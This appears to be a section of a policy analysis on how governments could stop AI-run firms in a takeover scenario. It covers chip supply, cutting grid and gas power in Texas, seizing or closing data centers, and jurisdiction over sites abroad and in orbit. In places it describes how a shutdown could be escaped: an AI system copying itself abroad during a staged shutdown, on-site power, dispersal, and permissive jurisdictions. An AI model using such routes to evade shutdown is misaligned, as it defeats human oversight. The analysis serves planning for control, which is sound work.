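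China's experience shows how hard it is to build a second chip supply chain. Its government has funded chipmaking and made it a political priority for many years, yet CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) finds that lithography and memory still hold the country back. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and took more than three years to reach volume production there, even with the help of every supplier it needed.

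AI could shorten these times. Engineering knowledge is part of what China lacks, and AI systems are quickly getting better at engineering. But somebody would still have to build the machines, and governments would have years to notice a project of that size and refuse it a permit. Version 1d of Critch's story, which has self-copying factories, leaves out this difficulty. To copy everything inside it, including its leading-edge chips, a factory would have to copy the 165-ton lithography machine needed to make them, which only one company in the world can build.

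An AI-run firm might settle for worse chips, as Huawei has had to. Those would keep a small business going, but a firm with a few slow chips would struggle to compete with rivals that still had millions of good ones from before the halt.

AI-run firms are more likely to gain their own chip supply if TSMC, ASML and the memory companies hand first their management and then their engineering to AI systems. This could happen much sooner than building a new supply chain, because it takes only a series of ordinary business decisions. Nothing close to it exists in 2026. Even if it did, the plants would still be in places like Taiwan, where a government could order them to stop. Stopping a plant takes far less skill than running one, so governments could still halt production as long as officers could get into the plants.

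## Cut the electricity

A data center that already has land and chips still needs a constant supply of electricity. Cutting that supply shuts down chips that a sales ban would leave running, and the people who cut it don't have to own the firm or enter its buildings. How much of the data center shuts down depends on what other sources of power it has.

### How a large data center gets its power

A large data center usually takes its power from a high-voltage transmission line. A substation on the site lowers the voltage, and the current passes through a battery system on its way to the servers. If the line fails, the batteries take over immediately and last for several minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. A growing number of sites also have behind-the-meter power, which is generated on site, mostly by gas turbines or gas engines, and does not pass through the public grid.

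| Source of power | How long it lasts | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Indefinitely | The utility, by opening a breaker |
| Batteries | Minutes | Nobody off the site |
| Diesel generators | Often a day or two, longer with deliveries | Fuel suppliers, or police who stop the tankers |
| On-site gas plant | As long as gas arrives | The pipeline company, by closing a valve, or the plant's operator |

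The gas plant that powers a data center may belong to a different company from the one that uses the computers. Fortune (2026) reports that Chevron is building a gas plant in West Texas to power a Microsoft data center. In such a case, a government could order the oil company to cut the power, and the company could lose its refineries and drilling permits if it refused.

A utility can cut a firm's power in seconds by opening a breaker, but it normally has a duty to serve its customers. It can disconnect a firm for unpaid bills or dangerous equipment, but it would need a court order or a new law to do so because it dislikes how the firm is run.

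### What Texas can switch off

Texas has given its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), unusually clear powers over data centers. ERCOT handles about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand. During a freeze in February 2021, millions of Texan households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. An executive at the power company NRG told Utility Dive that Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, could prevent a repeat. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), ERCOT forecast 130 to 150 gigawatts (GW) of extra demand by 2030, on a grid whose 2024 peak was 86 GW.

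The law is mainly about curtailment, an order from a utility or grid operator to a customer to cut its use of electricity. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, an emergency could go through three stages:

1. ERCOT uses the reserves it can buy on the market, including paid reductions by large customers who have volunteered.
2. It can then have utilities tell large customers with backup generators to run them or reduce their use.
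3. If supply still falls short, utilities disconnect customers against their will, which engineers call firm load shed.

In the third stage, utilities can cut off data centers that use 75 megawatts (MW) or more and joined the grid after 2025. Utilities must install the shutoff equipment before connecting such a site. The second stage would not halt a firm, because it could start its generators and keep computing.

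The state's Public Utility Commission decided an early test of the law in July 2026 (docket 59220). White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes two AI data centers that share a grid connection with a 265.5 MW wind farm. One was already required to switch off in an emergency. The developers argued that this would free all of the wind farm's power for the public, so the second, a 260 MW data center, should be allowed to stay on. The commission disagreed because the second data center would use the power that the first had given up.

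Both data centers must therefore be able to drop their full load within 30 minutes. Their combined load is 525.5 MW, about twice what the wind farm can produce. ERCOT had warned that companies could otherwise pair a huge data center with a token generator and protect most of their load. Utility Dive reports that the order provides for a physical breaker to disconnect the second site if necessary and asks ERCOT to give 60 minutes' warning "when practicable". The developer objected that such a fast shutdown would damage servers and lose data. The commission replied that the companies had accepted this risk in exchange for a quicker connection.

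A regulator can therefore make a large AI data center leave the grid in half an hour, without compensation. But it can do so only to protect the grid, regardless of what the computers are doing. If an AI-run firm were poisoning a river while the grid had plenty of power to spare, this law would give ERCOT no authority to cut it off. A legislature could add that authority, and the new law could take effect very quickly because the breakers would already be in place.

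Texas Governor Greg Abbott has shown that an executive can delay new grid connections without a new law. In August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect, and ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection study until the audit was complete. The audit covers who owns and controls each project, which could help a government find AI-run firms. It doesn't affect sites already connected.

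The 30-minute rule also gives data centers a reason to become harder to switch off, because generators bought for grid emergencies would work just as well during a halt. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, thinks sites like the one in docket 59220 now essentially need enough backup to run their whole load off the grid for a meaningful time, though he calls this an untested assumption. White & Case suggests the rule could encourage long-lasting storage and sites that never connect to the grid.

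### Why a halt would have to be staged

The power stations on a grid have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. If a very large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the stations briefly produce too much and the frequency of the current rises. Generators may then disconnect to prevent damage, which disturbs the balance again and can cause a spreading blackout.

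Data centers add to this danger because their equipment switches to backup power within milliseconds of detecting a disturbance. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia, about 60 data centers drawing roughly 1.5 GW disconnected from the grid at nearly the same time, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards. That grid stayed up, but it is much larger than the Texas grid. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) quotes an executive who thinks that losing 2.6 GW at once in West Texas could take down the whole region's grid. His company sells equipment that helps prevent this, but ERCOT also warns of instability.

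In July 2026 the commission voted 5–0 to require new data centers and cryptocurrency mines to stay connected through brief electrical disturbances. A cryptocurrency group expects this to cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, so it could earn back the cost in two to five weeks. A site that fails to stay on through a disturbance could be ordered to disconnect, so Texas can cut off a data center, but only for its electrical behaviour.

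Ordering every data center in Texas to switch off at noon might black out the state. ERCOT, the grid operator, would have to disconnect them in groups while power stations reduced their output to match. Giving everyone 30 minutes to switch off wouldn't stagger the shutdowns, because ten campuses that all waited until the last minute would drop off together.

If ERCOT disconnected 1 GW of data centers every half hour, it would take 17.5 hours to shut down the about 35 GW that the consultancy Aurora Energy Research expects Texas to have by 2030. The real pace would depend on where the sites were and how quickly nearby power stations could reduce their output. Even several days would matter little if the danger had built up over years, though an AI system trying to escape the shutdown could use the time to copy itself abroad.

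A firm with several large campuses could also threaten the government that it will drop all of its load at once. Ride-through rules are designed for equipment that trips by accident, and would do little to stop a firm from switching off on purpose.

### How much power is behind the meter

Developers have announced far more on-site power than they have built. Michael Thomas runs Cleanview, a company that tracks American power plants and data centers. In mid-2026 he counted 59 data centers with plans to generate about 90 GW of their own power. Only about 2 GW was operating, at four projects, and three-quarters of that operating capacity belonged to Elon Musk's xAI.

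The gap has narrowed since then. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives Cleanview's later figures, which cover gas plants only:

| Status of on-site gas power at US data centers, autumn 2026 | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Announced in total | Over 115 GW |
| Under construction | 15.8 GW |
| Operating | 4.9 GW |

Some of the increase may come from a change in method. In October, Cleanview replaced its periodic reports with a daily record of every generating unit (Thomas, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, 2026). The research firm BloombergNEF counts even more proposed capacity, 165 GW in the United States and 181 GW worldwide, but this isn't a forecast of what companies will build (EconoTimes, *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*, 2026).

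In late 2026, most American data centers still depend on the grid, because together they use tens of gigawatts and on-site gas plants can supply only part of that. If developers finish all the on-site gas plants now under construction, capacity will reach about 21 GW, more than four times today's level. A government that relied on cutting the grid connection would then have much less control over the newest and largest sites.

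A plant's capacity overstates the power it can supply steadily. Gas plants typically spend a third or more of the year out of service, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Off-grid developers allow for this by buying extra engines. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of computing equipment and will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Together the engines have a capacity of at least 2.1 GW, and the surplus can power cooling and make up for engines that break down.

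Some data center campuses will have no grid connection to cut. Amazon plans a 7.65 GW gas plant with 35 turbines in Pecos County, Texas. Thomas (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the site will be entirely separate from the state's grid, at least at first.

No single regulator is responsible for behind-the-meter power. State environmental agencies issue air permits for the turbines, and other bodies approve the pipelines and sometimes the sites. The Texas commission has some authority when a data center shares a grid connection with an existing generator. While the commission was drafting its rules for these cases, the developer EdgeConneX argued that a site with no link to the grid should not count as "interconnecting" under the law, according to the Texas Register (2026). Ohio approves behind-the-meter plants in 45 days, with no public notice or hearing.

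Regulators have more control over a power plant before it starts running. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant that would power an OpenAI and Oracle data center, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 target. In Memphis, xAI has used dozens of gas turbines since 2024, some without permits, and the legal battles continue. A government that needed to shut down a running plant quickly could not rely on air permits.

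### A campus with its own gas plant

Suppose a campus uses 1,000 MW, with 600 MW from its own gas plant and 400 MW from the grid. If the utility disconnects it, the campus has enough diesel generators to replace the missing 400 MW.

| Time | Power available |
|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 MW |
| First few minutes, with batteries | 1,000 MW |
| Next day or two, with diesel | 1,000 MW |
| After the diesel runs out | 600 MW |
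| If a third of the gas plant is also out of service | 400 MW |
| After the gas supply stops as well | 0 MW |

For the first day or two, the cut has no effect. After that the campus loses two-fifths of its power but a smaller share of its useful work, because its managers can drop the least valuable jobs first. They can also run the chips more slowly, which usually gets more computation out of each watt.

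The diesel could last much longer if deliveries continued. Producing 400 MW takes roughly 2.6 million litres a day, or more than 80 tanker loads. At a dollar a litre, the fuel would cost $2.6 million a day, while Thomas's figures imply that 400 MW of computing brings in $11 million to $13 million a day. The firm would therefore be willing to keep buying fuel, so shutting it down would also require someone to stop the deliveries.

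A sudden cut might do more damage than the table shows. If the gas plant's controls couldn't handle the loss of the grid, the turbines might trip too and black out the whole campus. A cut with 30 minutes' warning protects the public grid, but it would also let the managers reduce their load to what the plant could carry, which would help the firm keep running.

To stop the remaining 600 MW, a government would need authority over the gas supply. In Texas, the Railroad Commission regulates oil and gas, including pipelines within the state, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates the service of pipelines that cross state lines. In a gas shortage, Texas rules put homes and other essential users first, so a private plant serving a data center could lose its supply fairly early. But those rules are for shortages, as Senate Bill 6 is for grid emergencies, and neither regulator has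 a general power to cut off a gas customer because of how it runs its business.

A law meant to halt AI-run firms would therefore have to cover gas as well as electricity, and require the pipeline company to close the valve. The turbines would stop soon afterwards, because few sites can store much gas. The site in docket 59220 would need both an electricity order and a gas order, because besides the wind farm it has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction, which could run even if ERCOT opened its breaker.

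Other kinds of on-site power are harder to interrupt from outside. Amazon and the power company Vistra have applied to build a data center campus next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. A reactor runs for about 18 months between refuellings, so stopping fuel deliveries would achieve little. The federal nuclear regulator could, however, order it to shut down. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, so somebody would have to enter the site to disconnect them.

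### When China cut off the bitcoin miners

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the nearest precedent for cutting power to a whole computing industry. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve puzzles, which secures the currency's records and earns the winners new coins. In April 2021 China had about 46 percent of the world's mining, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

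On 21 May a committee of China's central government called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, citing financial risk. Provinces acted within weeks. On 18 June Sichuan told its power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mines within two days. The authorities didn't need an electricity shortage to justify the order, and they could give it to the utilities rather than the miners.

By early July the worldwide bitcoin network's computing power had fallen by about half from its May peak. It was back at its old level by about December, so moving or replacing the lost machines took about half a year. The American share rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August, mostly because China's 46 percent was gone. Without China, the same American machines would have made up 31 percent of the network, so only a small part of the rise could have come from machines moving there.

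Some mining in China resumed after the ban or had never stopped. The Cambridge estimates put the country's share of worldwide mining at zero in July and August but at 22 percent in September. These estimates rely on miners' internet addresses, and some miners had probably used foreign addresses to hide their location during the summer. Worldwide mining was back at its old level by the end of the year, so a Chinese share of around 21 percent means the ban had removed a little over half of China's mining. Hashrate Index, which also tracks the industry, still estimated China's share at about 14 percent in late 2025.

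AI hardware would be harder to move than bitcoin hardware. A bitcoin mine needs little more than cheap power, a shed and a basic internet connection, whereas large AI systems need heavy cooling, fast links between chips and a building with enough power. Such buildings are already scarce. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. A firm could still copy its software to rented machines abroad within hours. But most of the world's compute is in the United States, so if the power were cut there, the rest of the world could take over only a small part of the work.

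Bitcoin also recovers from lost computing power in a way that AI services don't. When miners leave, the network makes its puzzles easier. In July 2021 it made them 28 percent easier in one step, payments continued, and the remaining miners earned more. If a government cut power to an AI data center, the center's customers would lose their service or have to find another supplier, so the government would face much more pressure to restore the power.

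Bitcoin miners in China could hide by splitting their machines among small sites. A 1,000 MW data center campus is too big to hide that way, and Cleanview already tracks the construction of these campuses by satellite. But a freight broker's software might need only a few racks of servers, which would be as hard to find as a bitcoin mine in the back of a warehouse.

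## Seize or close the data centers

A data center with its own gas plant or solar panels can keep running after the utility disconnects it. Somebody then has to go in and switch it off, and only a state can lawfully do that against the owner's will. A government can do this without cooperation from shareholders, chipmakers or power companies, but it has to be willing to act.

### Would the great powers act?

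The researcher Carl Shulman made the best case that governments would seize or close the data centers, in the 2021 discussion under Critch's post on the production web. He first argued that only a few governments matter. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had economies worth over $40 trillion, and China's was worth over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. That share, about two-fifths, is too low because the world total adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and the other two figures don't. Without the adjustment, the world economy was about $85 trillion, and these countries produced nearly two-thirds of it. AI and computing were even more concentrated in them.

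These governments have legal authority over their companies and the force to back it up. Shulman's argument also requires enough intent alignment that a government's own AI advisers won't lie to it about a coming extermination. Such advisers would warn leaders that unregulated havens for AI were likely to kill them along with everyone else. Shulman expects leaders to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, which the great powers have avoided, rather than as they have to climate change. The great powers are few enough to strike a bargain, and they could accept a large economic loss and still stay ahead of smaller countries.

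Critch asked whether this meant that the American and Chinese cultures wouldn't race each other to give up control of their technology. He put the chance of a catastrophe of that kind at 10 percent or more, compared with about 3 percent for a takeover by a single system. He thought leaders might never hold the meeting Shulman expects, because a pro-automation subculture would gain ground in steps too small to alarm them.

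Shulman conceded that the two countries might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it much harder to believe that competition between companies could wreck the world unless alignment had failed badly in both companies and governments. He thought competition was dangerous mainly because it leads people to give poorly aligned systems too much freedom.

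Shulman's argument is stronger, given his assumption about advisers. Small steps escape people's notice because nobody adds them up, but an honest adviser could do so quickly. Critch's argument therefore requires leaders who don't ask their advisers or don't believe the answer. Another participant suggested that an honest AI could still be wrong. Leaders might trust AI with military decisions because it had done well at everything else, and it might sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats that led to a war. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough for that job should be able to forecast the danger.

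He acknowledged that his argument would fail if AI let small companies or countries match the superpowers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the superpowers could prevent it. A bargain among a few governments would then no longer be enough.

### What an American president could order

If a US president wanted to stop a data center full of AI-run firms within a week, the president's lawyers would start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike wouldn't stop them. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no such power, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given it to him. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is greatest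 when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when the act goes against the will of Congress. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize companies to settle labour disputes, and had decided against it.

The president therefore needs a statute, and the existing ones fit badly.

| Statute | What it allows | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Freezing property in which foreigners have an interest, once the president has declared an emergency | The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad |
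| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing or taking over wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war | Congress had telephone and telegraph lines in mind, and a data center may not count |
| Declaration of Taking Act (1931) | Compulsory purchase, with title passing as soon as the government deposits its estimate of the price in court | Another law must already authorise the purchase |

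Once Congress has authorised a compulsory purchase, the government can take the property quickly and argue with the owner about the price afterwards. But the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation, and a large AI campus with its chips can cost tens of billions of dollars.

Closing a site may cost the government much less than taking it. During the Second World War, the US government took over the Pewee coal company's mine to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses it had caused while running the mine. The government had also ordered gold mines to close in 1942, to free miners and equipment for other work. The owners sued, but in 1958 the Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that the government owed them nothing, partly because officials had never taken possession of the mines and partly because the country had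 been at war. The owner of a data center closed in peacetime would therefore have a stronger claim.

A closure is also easier to carry out than a seizure, because the government doesn't need anyone to run the data center. Truman wanted the steel mills to keep producing, so Sawyer had to leave the companies' own managers in charge of them.

Courts can stop an unlawful order, but they take time. A district judge ruled against Truman after three weeks, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case went on, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. A president who illegally closed a data center might keep it closed for eight weeks, or not at all if the first judge blocked the order and no higher court disagreed. Eight weeks would be long enough to stop an AI system that was about to do something terrible, but a closure that short would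 achieve little against an industry, since the firms would reopen when the case ended.

### Laws written for the purpose

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would give the executive the authority that Truman lacked. Two congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. The head of the Department of Homeland Security could give the order, but would have to consult the commerce secretary and the government's intelligence chief, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who had just won a place in his party's House leadership,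 wanted it passed before the end of the year.

The bill covers a system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The bill exempts incidents during structured testing and systems that nobody outside the company can use. Those exemptions matter because the bill followed a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI's models. As Broadband Breakfast points out, that breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

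A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Thomas estimates that AI computing brings in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, which is $27 million to $33 million a day for a 1,000 MW campus. The maximum fine would take most of that revenue, but the company might be able to pay it and stay open, so the government would still need officers to enforce the order.

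The act would also affect AI-run firms only indirectly. If the government shut down a big developer's model, a freight broker that rents its AI managers from that developer would stop operating, and so would every other customer of the model. A broker running its own copy of a freely available model might be unaffected.

Britain's ministers already have wider emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make regulations that confiscate property, with or without compensation, if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare. Those regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. In *Alex Sobel's amendment*, the Labour MP proposes changing a cybersecurity bill to allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them. The powers are meant for a catastrophic risk to lives, essential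 services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. A minister would have to write the regulations before the powers existed. If that happened before an emergency, officials could prepare, and data center operators would know who would contact them.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order providers of general-purpose AI models to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Such an order could deprive every AI-run firm in Europe of a particular model. But it would not close the data centers, so the chips would keep running, and the same model could go on managing firms in Texas or Singapore.

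### What happened at Nexperia

The Dutch government tried something close to a seizure in 2025 and found out how much of a company can be outside its control. Nexperia, a Nijmegen firm owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that go into almost every car. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, who also founded Wingtech, was moving technology and production out of Europe. The order didn't transfer any shares, but it let the minister block or reverse the company's decisions. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended the chief executive and gave a custodian control of nearly all the shares.

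Legally, this worked within days. The state had a statute it could use, the head office was in the Netherlands, and the court had replaced the man in charge. But Nexperia sent roughly 70 percent of its chips to China for packaging, and on 4 October the Chinese government barred the plants there from exporting. The Chinese subsidiary told its employees that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and the Dutch head office later stopped sending it silicon wafers. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico for lack of parts, and European carmakers warned that they might have to do the same. On 19 November, after China had begun to allow some chip exports again, Karremans suspended his order, which had lasted 50 days.

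Karremans wanted chips to keep flowing, so each stopped shipment was a setback for him. A government trying to halt a firm would accept the firm's losses but still worry about the carmakers' losses, and a rival government could exploit that, as China did. If an AI-run firm had its managers on servers in one country and its factories in another, anyone who seized only the servers or only the factories would face the same pressure.

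### Asking instead of ordering

Governments often get their way without using legal power. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found flaws in some of the encryption internet users rely on and reported them to the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping service, and the administration asked the companies to pause that work.

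It was hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies had paused. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that described restricted access to the findings, tighter security and new safeguards, but announced no pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A day later, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. On 7 December, unnamed sources said that all three had, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google's cryptography research had stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

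If the sources are right, a request stopped a line of research at three leading AI companies within a few months, without a statute, lawsuit or compensation. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models before release, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. Truman's formal order achieved less, and the Supreme Court struck it down after 55 days.

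But the companies had good reasons to agree. They had raised the alarm themselves, the work was a small part of their business, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that decisions about code-breaking belonged to the government. The arrangement was also secret, so nobody outside could check what had stopped. Companies would be less willing to close down altogether, and officials would find it much harder to ask this of ten thousand AI-run firms than of three laboratories whose leaders they can telephone.

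The NSA is now considering firmer rules, such as security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs, but eventually failed.

### How much closing the largest sites would remove

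Officers would have no trouble finding the biggest data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covers 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia, with satellite pictures and details of who operates them. The three largest in November 2026 were all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026):

- the Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment
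- Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 946 MW
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824 MW.

Together they can draw three and a half times as much power as the city of San Diego uses on average.

Closing the ten largest sites would still leave most of the world's AI running. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by Epoch AI, estimates that all the sites in its dataset held 26 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million, so the ten largest held at most that share. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since the launch of Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. On that trend, the largest site had about 650,000 by March 2026, or 3 percent of the world total. The other nine were smaller, so a reasonable guess for all ten is between 10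 and 20 percent. Their share of electrical power is probably a little lower, because the newest sites tend to have the most efficient chips.

New chips would soon make up for a loss of that size. The table assumes that factories keep delivering chips at a rate that would have made the world's installed compute grow 2.6-fold in a year without the loss, and that every new chip can be installed at a site that stayed open.

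| What the government closes | Share of the world's compute | Time for new chips to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest site | 3% | 11 days |
| The ten largest sites | About 15% | Under 2 months |
| Every site in Epoch AI's dataset | 26% | 3 months |
| Every site in the United States | About 72% | 7 months |

The last row understates the effect of closure, because buildings that can house so many chips are scarce outside the United States. But the general point holds for the smaller closures. A government that seized the ten largest data centers but let chip sales continue would gain less than two months. If it also stopped the sale of new chips, the loss of computing capacity would last.

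The remaining three-quarters of the world's compute is spread over sites that are harder to find. Epoch AI looks mainly for campuses that will use at least 100 MW when complete, and says smaller ones can add up to a significant amount. About one in five of its power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Large sites are slowly becoming better targets. If the compute at the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow 3.3-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for all compute, so that site's share of the total will rise. The five largest sites now planned would have about 9,100 MW between them by 2028. All five are in the United States, so one government could close them all. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether that government can be trusted to do it.

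Closing a data center is a blunt way to stop one firm, because the same site can serve many customers. Officers trying to stop a freight broker might also cut off a bank's computing. The broker might lose only some of its own computing and replace that by renting elsewhere.

### Sites abroad and in orbit

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. American marshals with a warrant can enter a data center in Indiana, but they would have to rely on Malaysian police to enter one in Malaysia.

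A government has authority over companies based in its territory, even when their machines are abroad. The United States could order an American cloud provider to shut down its foreign sites and prosecute the directors if they refused. Congress used similar authority over data in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American providers to hand over records covered by a valid warrant even if they store them abroad. But a host country that wanted to keep the site could forbid the local staff to obey, and Nexperia's Chinese plants show how quickly a company can split along a national border.

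Some sites are legally off limits to the government of the country they are in. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of its government's data in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" that Luxembourg's officers may not enter without Estonia's consent. In 2025 Saudi Arabia consulted on a law that would let foreign states run data centers there under their own rules. Estonia is only protecting its records from an invasion or a cyberattack. But a country that wanted to attract AI-run firms could promise not to enter their data centers, and then only the foreign government whose rules applied there could lawfully send anyone in.

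A treaty could close these gaps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. That exception suits a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would let an AI-run firm keep operating if its managers ran on models the treaty regarded as safe. A government worried about the production web would therefore need further terms.

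The law is fairly clear that moving a data center to orbit would not free it from government authority. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. An American company's orbital data center would be subject to American orders much as one in Ohio would be. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 chip, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centers.

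Police cannot enter a satellite, so a government would have to act through the satellite's operator. The operator needs radio licences, ground stations and launches to replace failed satellites, and governments control all of these. A company could weaken that control by registering its satellites in a permissive country, as shipowners do with their ships. The treaty limits this somewhat, because the country the rocket launches from remains liable for damage the satellite causes and so has a reason to ask what is on board.

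### When the software is already elsewhere

Closing a data center stops the chips inside it but doesn't delete copies of the software elsewhere. A trained AI model is a large file, and developers normally keep copies in many data centers to serve customers everywhere. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download. An AI-run firm would keep backups of its records too. All these copies need chips to run, so a closure still reduces capacity, but it can't eliminate a model or a firm.

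In the worst case, a hostile AI has spread around the world before anyone acts. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers how the United States could respond alone and at short notice. He assesses three extreme measures: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to counter the rogue system. None seems reliable. The pulse could provoke a nuclear war, an internet shutdown would cripple essential services and probably still be incomplete, and the specialised AI might itself get out of control. Vermeer concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis and, above all, to prevent one.

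This result is discouraging, but it assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers and threatens humanity as a whole, a situation that AI-run firms need not create. Vermeer deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, and says they are probably critical to any overall strategy. His paper therefore gives no reason to doubt that police could close a site. It does suggest that a government that waits until closing sites is no longer enough will have no good options left.

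A government might also wait because it doesn't know whom to act against. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack. AI-run firms would be easier to identify than anonymous agents if they had registered owners and known premises, but a memberless company renting computers in four countries might not be.

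### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that can't send officers into a rival's data centers might threaten to sabotage them instead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and no state tries because they all expect this. They think AI projects are fragile enough to make the threat credible, and that the great powers are more or less in this position already. They want states to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on what would count as a provocation and by keeping data centers away from cities.

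Critics doubt that the analogy with nuclear deterrence holds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were among those who objected soon after the proposal appeared. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. Here it would have to strike first, based on intelligence about how far a rival's research had got, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat is also weaker if the rival can rebuild quickly or spread its work over many sites. Supporters can answer that states would sabotage a project they believed threatened their survival with or without a theory, and that clear rules would at least reduce the risk of misjudgement. That is a fair defence of having rules, but rules wouldn't improve the intelligence.

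This kind of deterrence works much better against a single government project than against an economy of AI-run firms. A thousand companies that haul freight and make steel don't cross an obvious line on any particular day, and the threatened state would probably own shares in some of them. Each government would also be threatening companies that supply its own people.

The threat of foreign sabotage could even make AI-run firms harder to stop. A government that expected an attack on its data centers would want them guarded, dispersed and able to recover quickly, and might pay for these protections itself. This would explain the companies' strong defences, for which Critch gives no reason in versions 1a and 1c.

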